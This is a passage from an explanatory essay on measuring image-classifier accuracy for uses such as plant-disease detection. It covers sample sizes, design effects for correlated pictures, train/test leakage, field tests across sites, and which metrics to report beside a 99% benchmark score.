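Scores on FMoW have improved since then. The method in *Proposal2Adapter* (2026), which adjusts a pretrained model to new settings using a few pictures from them, scored 59.0% overall and 46.5% in the worst region, slightly below the 48.6% that the older network reached after training on recent pictures. A rival method did better in the worst region. Progress on iWildCam, the WILDS task of recognising animals in pictures from new camera traps, depends heavily on pretraining. Ordinary training of the original network gave a macro-F1 of 31.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP in *Proposal2Adapter* gave 35.2%. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports that a network trained from scratch got 93% of its training pictures right but had an F1 of only about 10% on new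 cameras.

Worst-group accuracy is unreliable unless every group has enough pictures. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) calls it extremely brittle on iWildCam, where some locations have only a handful of pictures. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on each of 20 farms, and the developer tests it on 20 independent pictures per farm. The classifier has about a 4% chance of scoring 75% or less on a particular farm, but a 59% chance of doing so on at least one of the 20. The developer might then look for a problem on a farm where the classifier works as well as it does on the others.

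### How many pictures a field test needs

For independent pictures, the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the accuracy, and 1.96 is the usual factor for 95% confidence. The developer doesn't know p in advance, but p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so using 0.5 is safe. For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives n = 385. If accuracy turns out to be about 90%, 139 pictures would have been enough.

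Pictures of the same plant are not independent. If a classifier misreads a plant once, it will probably misread it again from another angle. In the waste collection, all 11 pretrained networks that Jahan and colleagues tested failed on the same piece of potato peel, which appears in seven pictures. Let r be the correlation between the results for two pictures of the same plant, where 0 means that one tells us nothing about the other and 1 means that they are always both right or both wrong. With m pictures per plant, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor called the design effect:

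design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With 10 pictures per plant and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The developer therefore needs 385 × 5.5, or about 2,100 pictures, to get the same margin. Someone who treated those pictures as independent would report a margin of about 2 points instead of 5.

| Pictures per plant | Design effect | Pictures needed | Plants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 385 | 385 |
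| 2 | 1.5 | 578 | 289 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2,120 | 212 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 9,850 | 197 |

Taking two pictures of each plant instead of one reduces the number of plants the test needs by 96, but taking 50 instead of 10 reduces it by only 15. The test needs at least 193 plants, however many pictures the developer takes of each. If plants on the same farm also give similar results, the number of farms matters in the same way.

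The developer has to guess r before the test, but can calculate the margin afterwards without it. Jahan and colleagues did this by drawing 172 objects at random from their 172, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score from all the pictures of those objects. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the scores. For their best network, which had a macro-F1 of 98.8%, the interval was 94.5% to 99.4%.

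The lower limit may be too low. Several of the 23 classes have only five objects, and each of these classes would be missing from about 0.6% of draws. If the program counts a missing class as zero, the score drops by 1/23, or 4.3 points. This is probably what happened, because the lower limits for all 11 pretrained networks are 4.3 to 4.6 points below their scores. Drawing the objects separately within each class would avoid the problem.

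### Tomato frames from a field robot

Sapkota and colleagues took their tomato pictures in real fields, with overlapping leaves, soil and wind, and their networks scored nearly perfectly. But they split the frames at random, with 80% in the training set, so frames from the same run can end up in both the training and test sets. The scores may therefore resolve fewer of the doubts about PlantVillage than they seem to.

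In an unbroken sequence, a test frame would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the frame just before or after it was in the training set. The robot also carried its ten cameras in pairs, with the two in each pair 38 millimetres apart, and saved the pictures from both. If both pictures stayed in the dataset, the chance of a close match in the training set rises to about 99%. The test scores therefore mainly estimate accuracy on more frames from the same runs.

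A better split would keep together all the pictures from one pass along a row and from the pass along its other side, because the robot photographed the same plants from both sides. This would not fully solve the problem, because Sapkota and colleagues assigned the disease labels mainly by plot, and each plot had one disease. Other passes through the same plot would still be in the training set, so a network could learn to recognise the plot rather than the disease.

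Assigning whole fields to either the training set or the test set wouldn't work, because late blight had its own field and would be missing from one of the sets. The errors are consistent with networks using the field as a cue. In the August frames, the best-performing network separated late blight especially well and mostly erred by confusing the two diseases that shared a field. But those two diseases also look alike, which could explain the errors equally well. The robot's flash lamps should at least have reduced differences in light between the fields.

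To find out, the researchers would need plots with each disease in both fields, so they could train the classifier on images from one field and test it on images from the other. Their wider trials included a second research station, which could provide a stronger test if all three diseases occur there.

### Objections to field tests

A field test takes more work than setting aside part of PlantVillage. Someone has to visit and diagnose a few hundred plants, and a margin of error of 5 points for each of five regions requires five times as many plants. Splitting by group, however, takes almost no extra work if the photographers record which plant, farm and day each picture belongs to. Working this out later is much harder. Jahan and colleagues had to group their pictures with software and then check the groups by eye. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* couldn't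 run its comparison on a second satellite collection because it didn't have the scene identifiers.

Field tests also mix many causes of failure. Koh and colleagues could not fully explain the drop in Africa. They suggest that buildings there may have changed more than elsewhere, and that a different mix of building types may have contributed. They also checked whether a new satellite sensor was to blame, but accuracy declined gradually rather than dropping suddenly when the sensor came into service. The mix of causes is a good reason to run controlled tests as well, such as background swaps on the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, but it doesn't make the field score a worse estimate of accuracy in use.

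The estimate goes out of date. On FMoW, accuracy was 53.0% for the whole test period but only 48.1% for its last year, 2017. A leaf classifier's accuracy may also fall as growers change varieties and phones. The developer could repeat the test each season with a small new sample and publish the date with every score.

The most serious objection is that a test at one site is weak evidence of accuracy at others. Jahan and colleagues' networks did very well on new objects from northern Bangladesh, but the pretrained ones were 15 to 22 percentage points less accurate on pictures from Dhaka, even though they only had to choose among the 11 classes that the two collections share. No network recognised any of the Dhaka mango peel. The networks' ranking also changed, since ConvNeXt-T had been significantly better than MobileNetV3-L on the new objects from northern Bangladesh but scored 80.1% in Dhaka,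 where MobileNetV3-L scored 83.0%.

Testing at several sites and holding out each one in turn reduces this problem, but the number of sites limits the precision of the estimate. Suppose a classifier scores 92%, 90%, 88%, 80% and 75% on five farms that were not in its training data. The average is 85%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, even if the developer took thousands of pictures on each farm. Visiting more farms would narrow the margin much faster than taking more pictures on these five.

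### What to report beside a score of 99%

Asif and colleagues and *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* already give a score on outside pictures beside the one for PlantVillage. A paper that reports 99% on a near-uniform dataset should also give:

- the largest-class rate and the recall for each class, because a high average can hide a small class that the classifier never recognises
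- the kind of group that the researchers kept together in the split, and the number of groups on each side, because pictures of one leaf on both sides can inflate the score
- a margin of error based on those groups, and the results of several training runs, because a lead of a few pictures may be luck
- the accuracy on background alone and after swapping backgrounds between classes, because the classifier may be recognising the photo session
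- the accuracy on a second collection without near-duplicates, beside that of a classifier trained on the second collection, because the first may cover too few conditions or the second may simply be harder
- the intended use, with the date, the average and the worst-group accuracy of a test on pictures from that use, or a statement that nobody has run one, because readers may otherwise take the 99% for accuracy in the field.
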